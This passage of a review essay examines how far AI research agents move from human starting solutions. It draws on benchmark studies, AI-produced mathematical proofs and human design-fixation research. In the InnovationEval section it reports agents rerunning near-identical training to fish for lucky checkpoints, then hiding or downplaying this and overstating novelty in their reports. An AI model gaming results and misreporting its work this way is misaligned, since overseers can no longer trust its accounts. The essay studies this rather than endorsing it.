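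On each measure, the worst published method scores 0 and the best scores 50. The best published method for each task averaged 42.6 rather than 50 because different methods do best on different measures. The best agent, which used Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 28.1 on its first test and 36.0 on its final submission. It still beat the human average in two of the 12 research areas, scoring 50.1 against 41.3 in optimization and theory and 45.6 against 41.7 in robotics.

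Experts who read the submissions found that agents mostly recombined parts of the methods they had been shown and presented the result as new. Few components were actually new, and the agents usually didn't explain why these would help. A comparison of the code also found that agents tended to score higher when their code resembled the better baselines, most clearly for the three weakest models. The agents seem to have used the supplied methods as starting points, with the weaker models depending on them most.

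Lyu and colleagues also changed the instructions, asking agents to tune existing methods instead of inventing new ones. The two strongest models, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored about the same either way, while other models did better when asked to tune.

### How much of the gain tuning can explain

Researchers can measure how much tuning contributes by giving the same agent the same budget but allowing it only to tune. Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in part of a larger study, *Automating ML for Science*. They started agents from the best published model for each of 20 scientific benchmarks, which covered problems such as forecasting forest carbon and detecting cones in images of Mars. Each agent had eight GPUs for 12 hours and could not see the final test data.

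In each of the 20 cases, at least one of the four agents improved on the published model. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, with an average gain of 10.4%. For six benchmarks, the researchers repeated the unrestricted runs and added a run in which Opus could change only the hyperparameters listed in the original configuration.

| Task | Had the original authors tuned the baseline? | Gain, unrestricted | Gain, tuning only | Share from tuning |
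|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electrical power flow | Yes, by systematic search | 47.9% | 4.6% | 10% |
| Images of Mars | Yes, by systematic search | 45.9% | 4.3% | 9% |
| Chemical mixtures | Yes, by systematic search | 11.6% | 1.4% | 12% |
| Dark-matter signals | No | 7.5% | 3.5% | 47% |
| DNA activity | No | 6.1% | 2.7% | 44% |
| Changing objects in the sky | Yes, on validation data | 0.5% | 0.2% | 40% |

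The unrestricted gains are averages over four runs. Tuning accounts for 14% of the total gain across all six tasks, but the two tasks with very large gains dominate that total. The average of tuning's shares in the six tasks is 27%. By either calculation, most of the gain came from something other than tuning.

In the table, tuning accounts for a smaller share of the improvement when people had already tuned the baseline, but the gain from tuning was not smaller. Tuning raised scores by 1.4 to 4.6% on the three systematically tuned baselines and by 2.7 to 3.5% on the two untuned ones. The shares differ mainly because the other changes helped much more on two of the tuned baselines, and six tasks are too few to tell why.

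Those other changes were mostly familiar. On the Mars images, the agent replaced one standard object detector with another, which nearly doubled the accuracy on one of the two tasks. On power flow, the agent added a form of the evaluation measure to the loss, so that the network learned to satisfy the physical equations directly. This change took some insight into the problem, and the agent made it in only two of four runs, where the gains were about 65%, compared with about 30% in the others.

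Zhong and colleagues conclude that the gains came almost entirely from standard engineering techniques. Tuning was the most common strategy for all three agents whose work they classified. Opus tuned settings on 56% of the tasks and changed the model's architecture on 44%. The agents also narrowed their search over time. An agent that found a helpful change in the first hour often spent the rest of the run adjusting settings around it.

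Tuning can account for most of an agent's attempts but only a small part of its gain. An agent that swaps in a better detector once and then tries 100 learning rates has mostly been tuning, even if the swap produced nearly all of the improvement. Ordinary tuning could likewise match most of the late progress in Pelleriti and colleagues' program-evolution runs.

### Why a 94% figure says little about tuning

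The strongest claim that agents do not mostly tune their baseline comes from *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (Li, 2026). Two agents, one using Claude Opus and one using Gemini 2.5 Pro, ran 10,469 experiments over 27 days to detect collisions in dashcam videos. Among 838 experiments run after several software bugs were fixed, differences between architectures explained 94% of the variance in scores, and hyperparameter differences within architectures explained 6%.

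However, architecture can explain most of the variance in an agent's scores even when tuning produced all the improvement over the baseline. Suppose an agent tries two architectures equally often. Depending on the settings, the worse one scores 0.48 or 0.52 and the better one 0.88 or 0.92. Architecture then explains 99% of the variance. But if the baseline was the better architecture with a score of 0.88, the entire improvement to 0.92 came from tuning. Trying a few terrible architectures would raise architecture's share of the variance further.

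Architecture can also explain a high share of the variance when no agent chooses the configurations. Li reports that it explained 75% on a second set of collision videos, where configurations were chosen at random. The share also depends on how often each architecture appears in the data. On the original videos, it fell from 94% to 50% with ten experiments for each architecture.

The agents did choose well on one important part of the design, the backbone, which is a pretrained network that extracts information from the video. They settled on V-JEPA 2, by far the best of the six available. Once they had chosen it, the next part of the architecture explained only 3.5% of the variance. Most of these choices came from a menu that a person had written. The agents went beyond the menu by combining three backbones, and the best of those designs ranked tenth.

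Li also compares the agents with random search. After 50 experiments, the agents' best score was 0.985 and that of random search was 0.965. But Li started counting the agents' experiments after the last bug fix, ten days after they had first tried V-JEPA 2, while random search still had to find V-JEPA 2. Because the agents had this head start, the comparison doesn't show how much better they are at choosing experiments.

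### When faster code makes training longer

In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes*, Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) assigned agents to different parts of a training program, such as its architecture, data or optimizer. The agents shared a record of every experiment, including failures. They made 1,197 attempts to improve three public programs, with no human intervention during the search.

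Ning and colleagues classify 157 of the attempts, or 13.1%, as architecture work. Agents with other assignments sometimes rewrote parts of the program too, so 13.1% is a minimum for changes beyond tuning, and the other 86.9% of attempts were not all tuning.

The largest improvement came on a language model with a fixed training time. An agent noticed that the program computed attention with a slow method and switched to a faster one. A later edit used the time saved to train on more data. That edit accounted for more than half of the total gain in the model's benchmark score, which rose from 0.162 to 0.224.

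Whether this counts as tuning depends on the definition. Ning and colleagues present the attention change as a rewrite that hyperparameter search could not have made. Under Chi and colleagues' rules, faster code and longer training affect only how the run proceeds, so both edits would be grouped with tuning. The agents diagnosed a real problem and used the solution well, but they didn't change how the model learns. Ning and colleagues say that all three final programs combine known techniques.

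### Why the studies disagree

The studies differ in almost every respect that could affect the answer:

| Study | Starting point | What the agent could change | Budget | How the study assessed tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ferreira and colleagues | One hand-tuned script | 14 settings or the whole file | 24 hours of five-minute runs | Final scores against ordinary optimizers |
| Lyu and colleagues | Three or more published methods per task | One component | Three tests | Expert judgment and code similarity |
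| Chi and colleagues | Research code | Everything except the evaluation | Four hours on one GPU | Share of submissions |
| Zhong and colleagues | Best published models | Everything except the evaluation | 12 hours on eight GPUs | Share of the gain |
| Li | A menu of components | Mostly choices from the menu | 27 days | Share of the variance |
| Ning and colleagues | Public training programs | Most of the training code | 97 to 900 attempts per program | Share of attempts |

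Since so much changes from one study to the next, comparisons within a single study are better evidence of what matters.

A better baseline clearly leaves less room for improvement. One program in Ning and colleagues' study was the leading entry in a public contest. Contestants had lowered its error measure from 1.2244 to 1.0810, and agents lowered it to 1.0722 in 900 attempts, contributing 6% of the total reduction. Starting from an ordinary public program, the same system raised the language model's benchmark score by 39% in 200 attempts. The two measures aren't comparable, but a small gain on a record-holding program may reflect the program's quality more than the agents' tendency to make small changes.

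Letting an agent edit more code helps only if its model can use the freedom. When Ferreira and colleagues let models edit the whole file, one with 0.8 billion parameters made no improvement, finishing with a score of 0.9910 (lower is better). A 27-billion-parameter model reached 0.9814, and Opus 4.6 reached 0.9770. Lyu and colleagues found that letting agents edit more of the code didn't improve results and often led to irrelevant changes that made results worse.

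Short tests can discourage larger changes. In Chi and colleagues' study, an agent had four hours to develop code that might later train for 12 hours, so it could not complete even one full training run. Longer or more frequent tests don't always solve this problem. On five language-model tasks, Lyu and colleagues let agents replace two of their three full-size tests with a larger number of smaller ones. Only one of five models improved, and the others generally did worse, because the agents often chose experiments that didn't help them predict the full-size result.

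Chi and colleagues also varied how much reasoning the agents did. From the lowest setting to the highest, the share of submissions that changed how the model learns rose from 8% to 64%, and the average score rose from 0.094 to 0.196. These submissions scored 0.100 higher on average than the others, so the increase of 56 percentage points in their share would account for about 0.056 of the rise, or a little over half. Fewer failures explain some of the rest, since 12 of the 19 attempts that produced no usable model came from the two lowest settings.

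The tendency to tune therefore varies, even within one generation of models. An agent with too little time to reason may adjust a learning rate because that edit is easy and unlikely to break the program. More reasoning led agents to attempt larger changes, and Prime Intellect's later runs show that newer models can gain far more from such changes. In both studies, the methods that worked best were already known.

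## Have AI systems found results far from any human baseline?

A result can be far from its baseline because it uses a different algorithm, because its central idea wasn't in the prompt or files, or because that idea wasn't anywhere in the literature. Lion is a different algorithm from its seed, AdamW, but its central idea wasn't new, since signSGD had already used the sign of the gradient.

It is hard to show that an idea was absent from the literature. Language models learn from a large share of what people have published, companies rarely disclose which texts they used, and an old idea may sit in another field under another name. A search that finds no precedent doesn't prove that none exists. Researchers can avoid part of this problem by picking a human invention too recent to be in a model's training data and asking the model for something equally good. The model then can't copy that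 invention, though its own idea may still not be new.

### Matching an invention the models had not seen

The research group Epoch AI built such a test, InnovationEval, summarized in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026). The human invention was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method in which a language model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Each agent received existing code, a strong baseline and 3,000 GPU-hours, but no internet access. It had to invent a new method of post-training (the further training of a language model that can already predict text), implement it, and beat the baseline.

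| Model | Knowledge of SDPO | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | 35% of SDPO's gain, or 15% after adjustment |
| Claude Fable 5 | None | No improvement |
| GPT-6 Astra | Probably from training | Highest score of all, but below SDPO |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Probably from training | Below SDPO |
| Claude Fable 5, second test | Full text of the paper | Below SDPO |

The 35% figure overstates the gain because Sol's method made training much slower. The gain was 15% at similar training times, counting only the parts of the method that the task allowed. Even that gain seems to have come from earlier methods that Sol had access to.

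The agents' own reports would have given a different impression. Both Sol and Fable 5 repeated nearly identical training runs so that random variation would make a useless method look better. Fable 5 said it ran the repeats "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its report mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out. Both agents also overstated the novelty of their methods in these reports, so an agent's own account is poor evidence that its method is original.

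Even the models that knew about SDPO had trouble using it, so invention wasn't the only obstacle. Astra built its method on a partial version of SDPO without saying so. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several experiments went badly, even though the method works. An agent that can't get the full benefit from a known method will probably also get too little from its own good ideas, so the 15% may understate the quality of the agents' ideas. Prime Intellect's agents similarly abandoned new optimizers without retuning them. In an older and smaller trial, *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, agents using Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Code attempted four research ideas, three of which failed during implementation or evaluation.

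InnovationEval has so far used only one human invention, a successful one. Other human teams may have spent 3,000 GPU-hours on the same problem and found nothing worth publishing. These agents fell short of a good human result, which is a higher bar than a typical human attempt.

### What 936 agents chose to study

Ahmad, Schmidgall and colleagues gave agents much more freedom in *A Society of AI Scientists* (2026). For twelve weeks, 936 agents in 35 human-run laboratories wrote 936 studies, reviewed each other's work and exchanged about 9,500 messages. People supplied the hardware, budgets and research topics, but were not supposed to write code or edit papers. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes two comparisons with human research.

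In the first, two Gemini models rated 202 agent studies and 202 matched human preprints on a ten-point scale, without knowing which were which. The agents scored 2.01 points higher on experimental rigour and 0.39 points lower on novelty. The second comparison covered continual learning, the problem of teaching a model new things without making it forget old ones:

| Share of papers that | 125 agent studies | 166 human conference papers |
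|---|---|---|
| Introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, metric or problem setting | 20% | 90% |
| Proposed a fix that beat the strongest baseline | 11% | 76% |

The true difference in novelty is probably between these two results. Major conferences had accepted all the human papers in the table, and reviewers select for new methods that beat baselines. The agent studies had no such filter, and the agents' community gave negative results equal credit. The small gap in the ratings is also weak evidence, because language models are unreliable judges of research. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Evans (2026) collected 6,749 scientists' ratings of AI-generated ideas and found that automated judges agreed only weakly with the scientists.

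In one of the study's controlled trials, agents that could see each other's scores crowded around an early leader instead of exploring. One agent's early success can therefore become the starting point for many others, even if no person supplied it.

Removing the human starting code is another way to test how much agents depend on it. The system in *The AI Scientist* (2024) ran experiments in three areas of machine learning, starting each from a human-written code template. Its 2025 successor, The AI Scientist-v2, works without these templates. It also explores a branching tree of experiments and uses newer models, so comparing the two systems' papers wouldn't isolate the effect of the templates. That would require running the same system with and without them.

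### The exponent of matrix multiplication

The strongest evidence that AI systems can get far from human baselines comes from mathematics in autumn 2026. The number of operations needed to multiply two very large n×n matrices grows roughly as a power of n, called the exponent of matrix multiplication. By 2024, people had lowered the upper bound on this exponent to about 2.371, and many expected its true value to be 2. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) reports that OpenAI released a bound of 2.258 in late September, one of 9/4, or 2.25, on October 2, and a proof on November 24 that no algorithm can do better.

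*Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam, 2026) explains the upper bound. It starts from the fact that two polynomials with a and b coefficients can be multiplied using a + b − 1 multiplications, instead of the ab that the school method uses. Karatsuba's algorithm does this for polynomials with two coefficients each, using three multiplications instead of four.

The proof turns this operation, which takes little computation, into matrix multiplication. Suppose a program can multiply one polynomial by each of four others, where all five have three coefficients.

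1. One rule exchanges two products of equal length for one that is longer by a coefficient and one that is shorter by a coefficient. Three uses of it turn the lengths 3, 3, 3, 3 into 5, 3, 2, 2.
2. Another rule extracts three products of length 1 from the product of length 5. Two come from its ends, and the third fits in between.
3. A product of length 1 multiplies a polynomial by a single number, which is already a simple matrix product. The proof combines huge numbers of these into products of square matrices.

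Repeating such exchanges on many copies gives the bound of 9/4. Like the flips that lead to Karatsuba's algorithm, the exchanges in step 1 save nothing by themselves, but they make step 2 possible.

OpenAI's proof relies on a theory that Volker Strassen published in 1988, and the exposition also uses an inequality that Arnold Schönhage published in 1981. But Amanov and colleagues credit the proof with new ideas, and Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication*, single out a rule for separating products that share a factor. The proof used tools that had been available for decades, but it didn't use the laser method, which people had been refining and which produced the earlier records.

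People have since used the AI's proof as a starting point for their own work. OpenAI's proof shows that fast algorithms exist but does not construct them. In *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings* (2026), Rafael Pass generalized the proof's step of getting three products from one and used the result to build explicit algorithms.

The lower bound looks further from earlier work. Previous results had shown only that matrix multiplication needs some constant multiple of n² products, such as 2.5n², which leaves an exponent of 2 possible. The new proof shows that an algorithm with an exponent below 9/4 could be used to repeatedly compress networks that check whether all the words in a list are different, until the networks became smaller than a separate theorem allows. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* that an unnamed internal model wrote the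 paper and solved another problem, open since the 1970s, along the way. Nobody had asked for that second result, and two outside mathematicians were the first to notice it, so the model had chosen at least part of its approach itself.

Xie (2026), in *What the Machine Invented*, looked for new ideas in the proofs from 38 of the 372 sets of related problems in OpenAI's October release. An AI system read each proof, picked out up to three central techniques, and searched the literature for precedents. Xie rates a few techniques as new, including one in the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns problems that are hard even to solve approximately. Many others are new combinations or established methods in new settings. For example, one proof applied a 1983 theorem about maps without approximate fixed points to a question about infinite groups.

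Xie found no new foundational theory in the proofs, and some proofs contained uncited rediscoveries of known ideas. These ratings are provisional because the searches were incomplete, but they suggest that the proofs reached distant results mostly by recombining human mathematics, with some devices that have no known precedent.

### Local smoothing and the Riemann hypothesis

OpenAI's proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which concerns how sharply waves can focus, also went far beyond existing results. It settles the Kakeya conjecture, which says that a set containing a unit line segment in every direction must have full dimension. *A Kakeya estimate for sticky sets using a planebrush* (2026) recounts that Wang and Zahl settled the three-dimensional case in 2025. The AI's proof covers every dimension. It also superseded the estimates in *Restriction estimates using multilinear Kakeya*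 (2026), previously the best known for a related problem in several dimensions.

A much stronger theorem can come from a familiar method. *OpenAI's proof of the local smoothing conjecture* (2026) explains the argument in the language of harmonic analysis, the field the conjecture came from. The planebrush paper contrasts OpenAI's proof with its own, which counts how lines and tubes intersect, so the AI's method differs from at least one human approach. A finished proof omits the prompts, failed attempts and advice behind it, so it can't show how much people guided the search.

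Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, says he guided Claude's approach to the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture about where the zeros of the zeta function lie, until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, "Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis", November 2026). Alpöge already knew the subject well. *Simple zeros of the Riemann zeta-function* (2026) cites an August 2026 paper by Alpöge and Furman, which shows that more than two thirds of these zeros are simple and lie on the line where the hypothesis places them all. Claude therefore started with an expert's direction and probably went beyond what he could have supplied.

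According to *The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026), Alpöge released a four-page note and more than 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, on November 20. Alpöge had not yet mastered the mathematics surrounding the argument. The organizations behind Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof the next day.

A proof can be known to be correct before anyone can say how original it is. Torres (2026), in *No. 036*, reports that mathematicians have organized a project to extract a readable argument from a certificate that "no one yet understands". A written version, *On a complete written proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), cites earlier work on representation theory and the geometry of numbers, so the argument appears to draw on established theory. Specialists can't tell how far the argument is from what people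 had tried until they have traced its central steps.

### Checking, cheap scores or reasoning?

These proofs went much further beyond human work than anything the machine-learning agents achieved. One possible reason is exact checking, since a computer can verify a proof completely while a training run gives a noisy score. Another is cheap evaluation, which lets a system test many candidates. A system may also travel further by reasoning about a problem than by editing a program to raise its score. The cases combine these conditions differently:

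| Task | Exact check | Cheap score for each attempt | Main activity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small matrices, flip-graph search | Yes | Yes | Random edits | Records a few multiplications lower |
| Kissing number in 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve | Yes | Yes | Editing programs | 593 spheres |
| Kissing number in 11 dimensions, the Station | Yes | Yes | Experiments and reasoning | 604 spheres |
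| Exponent of matrix multiplication | Yes | No score for an unfinished proof | Reasoning | Exact answer |
| InnovationEval | No | No | Reasoning and training runs | 15% of a human method's gain |

Flip-graph search has exact checking and fast evaluation, but these haven't been enough to take it far beyond human results. A scheme that multiplies n×n matrices with r multiplications gives an upper bound of log r / log n on the exponent of matrix multiplication. The 47-multiplication scheme for 4×4 matrices modulo 2 therefore gives 2.78, and the 245-multiplication scheme for 7×7 gives 2.83. Both bounds are much weaker than the 2.371 that people had reached by theory, partly because the best bounds come from constructions for matrices too large for such a search to represent. AlphaGo Zero did go far beyond human play with exact rules and quick games, but self-play also gave it steadily improving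 opponents.

Exact checking may also come too late to guide the search. "Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding" (OpenAI, October 2026) dates the local smoothing proof to October 18 and its Lean version to the following day. The model had found its argument before the formal check, although similar checks may have helped to train it. Xie also rates the main device in a proof about Hilbert's tenth problem as new, and that proof had no Lean version. Formal checking is more clearly useful for deciding whether to trust a proof. As Maier notes, OpenAI withdrew three unformalized manuscripts in October after a sign error was found.

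The kissing-number problem provides some evidence that reasoning helps, because AlphaEvolve and the Station had the same exact test. *Autonomous Mathematical Discovery in an Open-World Multi-Agent Environment* (Wesley, 2026) describes the Station, where agents choose their own research directions, run experiments and share their findings. They found new arrangements of 604 spheres, compared with AlphaEvolve's 593. On the Station's problems more generally, agents also proved theorems explaining why their constructions work, and some of the constructions form infinite families. A program that only raises a score for one problem size can't provide such results. But the Station also used newer models and several agents, so reasoning may not account for the whole difference.

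Evans's survey also supports this, since models without reasoning produced a narrow set of similar ideas and reasoning models produced a wider range. Reasoning can't be enough on its own either, because the agents in InnovationEval also reasoned. It may help most where it can also show whether an idea works. A mathematician or a model can check a step in a proof by thinking it through, but has to train a network to find out whether a new training method helps.

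The evidence can't separate this explanation from differences in the models, the computation and the choice of problems. OpenAI used an unreleased model for its November proof, while InnovationEval tested public ones. The October release contained 722 manuscripts, but a collection of successes doesn't show how many attempts failed. InnovationEval set its agents a single task and reported the failures. To isolate the effect of reasoning, researchers would have to give one model the same mathematical problem both as a scored program to edit and as a theorem to prove, allow equal computation for each, and count every attempt.

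## Are human researchers less bound to their starting points?

AI agents are unusually attached to their baselines only if people, given the same baselines, would move further away. The public records of the NanoGPT speedrun allow a comparison. In April 2026, METR classified the contest's first 77 records. Over almost two years, 36 contributors had cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43, a 31-fold speed-up. One researcher, with help from Claude Code, judged how obvious each idea was and where it came from:

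| Origin of the idea | Combined speed-up | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Imported directly from a paper or software library | 6.7-fold | 55% |
| Adapted from existing work with major changes | 3.0-fold | 32% |
| Invented in the contest | 1.6-fold | 14% |

The shares use a logarithmic scale because successive speed-ups multiply.

Most of the speed-up also came from fairly simple ideas. Shallow ideas, such as tuning a setting or updating a library, and moderate ones, which take some expertise, together produced a speed-up of about 21-fold. All the deeper ideas together contributed a further factor of about 1.5. One contestant gained 30% mainly by switching to a newly released function for computing attention.

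Training time understates the value of some inventions, though. The third record introduced the Muon optimizer, which developers later used to train much larger models, including Kimi K2.

People invented more as the contest went on. Only one of the first 20 records was an invention, compared with a third of the later ones. METR later estimated that an imported idea takes about two hours of work per 1% of speed-up and an invented one roughly eight times as long, so it makes sense to borrow first. These estimates are speculative because they come from a language model that read the code changes, and they only weakly matched contributors' recollections.

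Even the later progress came in small steps. From about the 19th record onward, contestants cut the training time by 57%, but no single contribution cut it by more than 8%. They also did a lot of tuning. One spent a couple of days almost entirely on tuning a technique from a paper, for a gain of 0.3%.

Four of the 77 records credit an AI agent alongside a person. METR's researcher rated all four as shallow to moderate, and none as an invention. But he or she didn't find them clearly different from recent human records. If a third of recent records are inventions, four picked at random would include none about 20% of the time. One of the agents found that the compiled code had been ignoring a setting, a bug people had missed for months.

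### The same starting program and the same money

In July 2026, METR proposed a more direct comparison, the expenditure horizon. It is the budget at which an agent and human researchers, starting from the same solution, make equal progress. If A(x) is the agent's percentage improvement after spending x dollars and H(x) is the human improvement for the same money, the horizon is the budget x* at which

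A(x*) = H(x*).

The definition assumes that agents do better on small budgets and people do better on large ones, so an agent that stayed ahead at every budget would have no horizon.

For the speedrun, METR estimated that people need about 16 hours for each 1% improvement. At $150 an hour, that comes to roughly $2,500, so H(x) = x / 2,500. METR then gave six models up to $10,000 each to improve the 78th record, which trains in about 86 seconds. Claude Opus 4.8 had the longest horizon, $3,300, at which both it and the human line reach about a 1.3% improvement. GPT-5.5's horizon was $2,300. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 had horizons of zero because their apparent gains disappeared when METR reran their programs.

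By this measure, the agents are more closely tied to the starting program than the human community is. Opus 4.8 improved on its starting point by about 1.5%, whereas $10,000 of human work would yield an improvement of about 4%. Humans also kept making progress at a roughly constant rate as the training time fell from three minutes to one and a half. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 variants of its program, largely different combinations of a few settings. The speedrun's maintainer described the agents' changes as "mostly fiddling with knobs", but thought GPT-5.5's faster way of loading data was a good idea.

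The size of the gap depends heavily on the estimated cost of human work:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% improvement | Horizon, Opus 4.8 | Horizon, GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

With the highest estimate, Opus 4.8 would still have been ahead of people when its budget ran out.

The true human cost is probably above $2,500. METR puts all contributors' work over two years at about 1,650 hours, but one contributor spent about 500 more hours thinking about and discussing ideas. The human figure also leaves out computing costs and the research behind borrowed ideas. The agents' costs include their experiments, which made up 70 to 90% of the total in most runs.

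Other choices favour the agents. The maintainer would accept changes worth only about 60% of Opus 4.8's improvement and 50% of GPT-5.5's, because the rest fit the contest's exact target too closely. Newer models may also keep improving for longer, as Claude Fable 5 did in Prime Intellect's version of the contest.

The human line also describes a community in which each person starts from the latest record, while each agent worked alone. So it can't show whether an individual researcher would have moved further from the starting program than an agent did.

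### Engineers who copied the flaws

Psychologists have tested individuals more directly. In 1991, David Jansson and Steven Smith asked engineering designers for as many solutions to a problem as possible, and showed half of them a drawing of an example solution. *Using Precedents in a Design Task* reports that participants had an hour, and that the experimenters counted how many of the example's features appeared in their designs. Those who had seen the drawing used more of its features, including ones that violated the instructions. Jansson and Smith called this design fixation.

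Copying a good feature can be sensible, so copying a flaw is better evidence of fixation. *Overcoming design fixation through education and creativity methods* (Howard, Maier and colleagues, 2013) used three of the original problems with deliberately flawed examples. The examples were a spill-proof cup that could leak, a measuring device for blind people that could measure only fixed amounts although the task called for continuous measurement, and a bicycle rack that made it hard to load bicycles in the middle.

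An experimenter could test an automated search the same way, by planting a flaw that lowers the seed's score and checking whether the final program still has it. A remaining flaw would indicate fixation, whereas similarity to the seed could also mean that the search kept useful parts of the seed.

Expertise doesn't reliably prevent people from fixating on an example. Linsey, Tseng and colleagues (2010), in *A Study of Design Fixation, Its Mitigation and Perception*, analysed designs by 31 people, most of them academics who taught or studied engineering design. Each had 45 minutes to design a peanut sheller for places without electricity. Twelve saw an example that used a gasoline-powered press, which crushed the shells but didn't separate out the nuts. Ten saw the same example along with material meant to counteract its influence, and nine saw neither. The twelve who saw only the example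 produced significantly fewer ideas than the nine and reused more of the example's eight features. They also proposed gasoline engines more often, and only partly noticed the example's influence.

Replications have had mixed results. *Fixation Effects* (Purcell, Williams and colleagues, 1993) reports that early attempts to repeat the 1991 result mostly failed. In the paper's own experiment, fixation appeared only when the researchers used the original example and designers from the original discipline. Purcell and Gero (1996) found fixation in mechanical engineers but not in industrial designers, and attributed the difference to industrial designers' training, which encourages them to produce something distinctive.

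Examples can also reduce the variety of ideas without distorting anyone's thinking. Perttula and Liikkanen (2006), in *Exposure Effects in Design Idea Generation*, point out that people may not offer a common solution they would otherwise have offered, because the example already shows it. In an earlier experiment, participants who saw examples at the start covered fewer categories of solution than those who saw them after 20 minutes. Designers may also deliberately reuse part of an example to complete a design whose other parts are new. Neither explanation accounts well for why people copy an example's flaws.

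Staying near an example does not necessarily make the results worse. Sio, Kotovsky and Cagan (2015), in *Fixation or inspiration?*, combined the results of 43 design studies. People who saw examples produced fewer categories of ideas, but their ideas were more novel, and those who copied more tended to have better solutions. A single, uncommon example helped most. Sio and colleagues suggest that such an example leads people to search one unfamiliar area deeply. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues found that the better language-model optimizers made small improvements within a narrow region.

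### Comparing groups of people with one model

In *Understanding Design Fixation in Generative AI* (2025), Chen, Song and colleagues compared 96 office chairs with 105 chairs from the Red Dot design competition. Ten novice designers had created the office chairs using ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney. The researchers measured what share of the words describing each set's functions and appearance were not used for the other set. This share was 67.4% for the AI-assisted chairs and 78.2% for the competition chairs.

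That difference is weak evidence of fixation. The two sets had the same 86 words in common, so the one with the larger vocabulary necessarily had the higher share. The images are somewhat better evidence, since the AI-generated chairs differed from each other in shape about 15% less than the competition chairs did. But this still compares what novices made in half an hour with entries in a professional competition. The models also had no example to copy, so the experiment measured how similar their designs were, not how closely they followed a starting solution.

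*AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) has broader evidence from five datasets of human and AI ideas. The AI ideas were significantly less diverse in all five. In one dataset, however, the 774 human ideas came from 42 students, while the 781 AI ideas all came from GPT-3. The students averaged about 18 ideas each, and some of the variety in their ideas must have come from differences between them. A group of people can therefore be more diverse than a model even if each person is as repetitive as the model.

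### When a whole field stays on one path

Communities can also get stuck with early choices. In 1985, the economist Paul David argued that the QWERTY keyboard had survived because typists learned the layout that employers used, and employers bought the keyboards that typists knew. An early choice could therefore remain the standard long after the original reasons for it had disappeared.

In 1989, W. Brian Arthur modelled how chance can produce this kind of lock-in. Suppose half of all buyers value technology A 10 points more than B, and the other half value B 10 points more. Each earlier buyer of a technology makes it worth one point more. Buyers follow their preferences at first, but once B is 11 buyers ahead, even those who prefer A will choose B, so its lead keeps growing. If the two types of buyer arrive in random order, one technology will eventually take over, and the order of the early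 arrivals determines which one.

Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed the keyboard example in 1990. They argued that the evidence for the rival Dvorak layout was poor and that a US government test in the 1950s had found no advantage in retraining typists. In later work, they argued that dependence on the past does not always mean avoidable loss, because an early choice may do no harm, or people may regret it only because of something they learned later. They regard lock-in as a market failure only if people could have known about a better option and switching to it would have been worth the expense, and they found little evidence that this is common.

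Research ideas can also succeed because they suit the available hardware and software, whether or not they are better than their rivals. The computer scientist Sara Hooker called this the "hardware lottery" in 2020. Neural networks, for example, advanced quickly once researchers could train them on chips designed for computer graphics. Nobody knows how well the neglected ideas would have done on hardware built for them, so it is hard to tell how much progress has been lost. The results of this lottery also affect AI agents, since they use the same chips and libraries as people.

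### What a community has that one run lacks

A research community includes people who start from different ideas. Two leading speedrun contributors interviewed by METR work in very different ways. One inspects the trained model for oddities, rarely reads papers and deliberately looks for strange ideas. The other tries to keep up with the papers in the field. Repeated runs of one model from one starting program have less of this variety, because every run begins with the same training and the same code.

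Newcomers may also question choices that an inventor no longer notices. *Creativity and fixation in the real world* examines the development of a saw, an electrical plug and a bicycle wheel, and finds that designers' earlier breakthroughs could hinder later ideas.

How much people see of each other's work affects how independent their starts are. *Innovating with Generative AI*, a 2026 review of creative bottlenecks, describes research on design contests. Designers who can see the leading entries produce work that is better on average but much less original than the work of designers who can't. The speedrun is an open contest, which may help explain why its contributors make so many small improvements to the latest record.

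People in a community also pursue different goals. Imported ideas contributed most to the speedrun, and many came from people working on something else. One contributor's reading about batch sizes for a blog post led to a 2.0% speed-up. An automated run with a single evaluator would discard a result that didn't raise its score, even if the result could help another project. Language models do learn from the published work of people with many goals, but they have less access to unpublished attempts and informal conversations.

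Finally, people can change the problem they are working on. Speedrun contestants can't do this because the contest's rules fix the target and the hardware. Gideoni and colleagues did it when they reformulated the uncertainty inequality, an option that the automated methods they tested didn't have.

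## What helps a search leave its starting point?

An automated search can imitate some features of a research community by running from several starting points, keeping results that don't raise the current score, or using suggestions from a second model. Any of these methods may improve the final score without making the search depend less on its starting solution, because the method may simply have given the search a better one.

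To tell these effects apart, researchers need to start from at least two seeds and run each with and without the remedy on the same budget. If the remedy reduces dependence on the seed, the final scores from different seeds will be closer together with the remedy than without it. Gungordu and colleagues came close to this design when they ran EPOCH and CALM from both a standard seed and a useless one. Most tests of remedies use only one seed, so they can't show whether a remedy would work as well from another.

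### Rewarding new behaviour instead of a higher score

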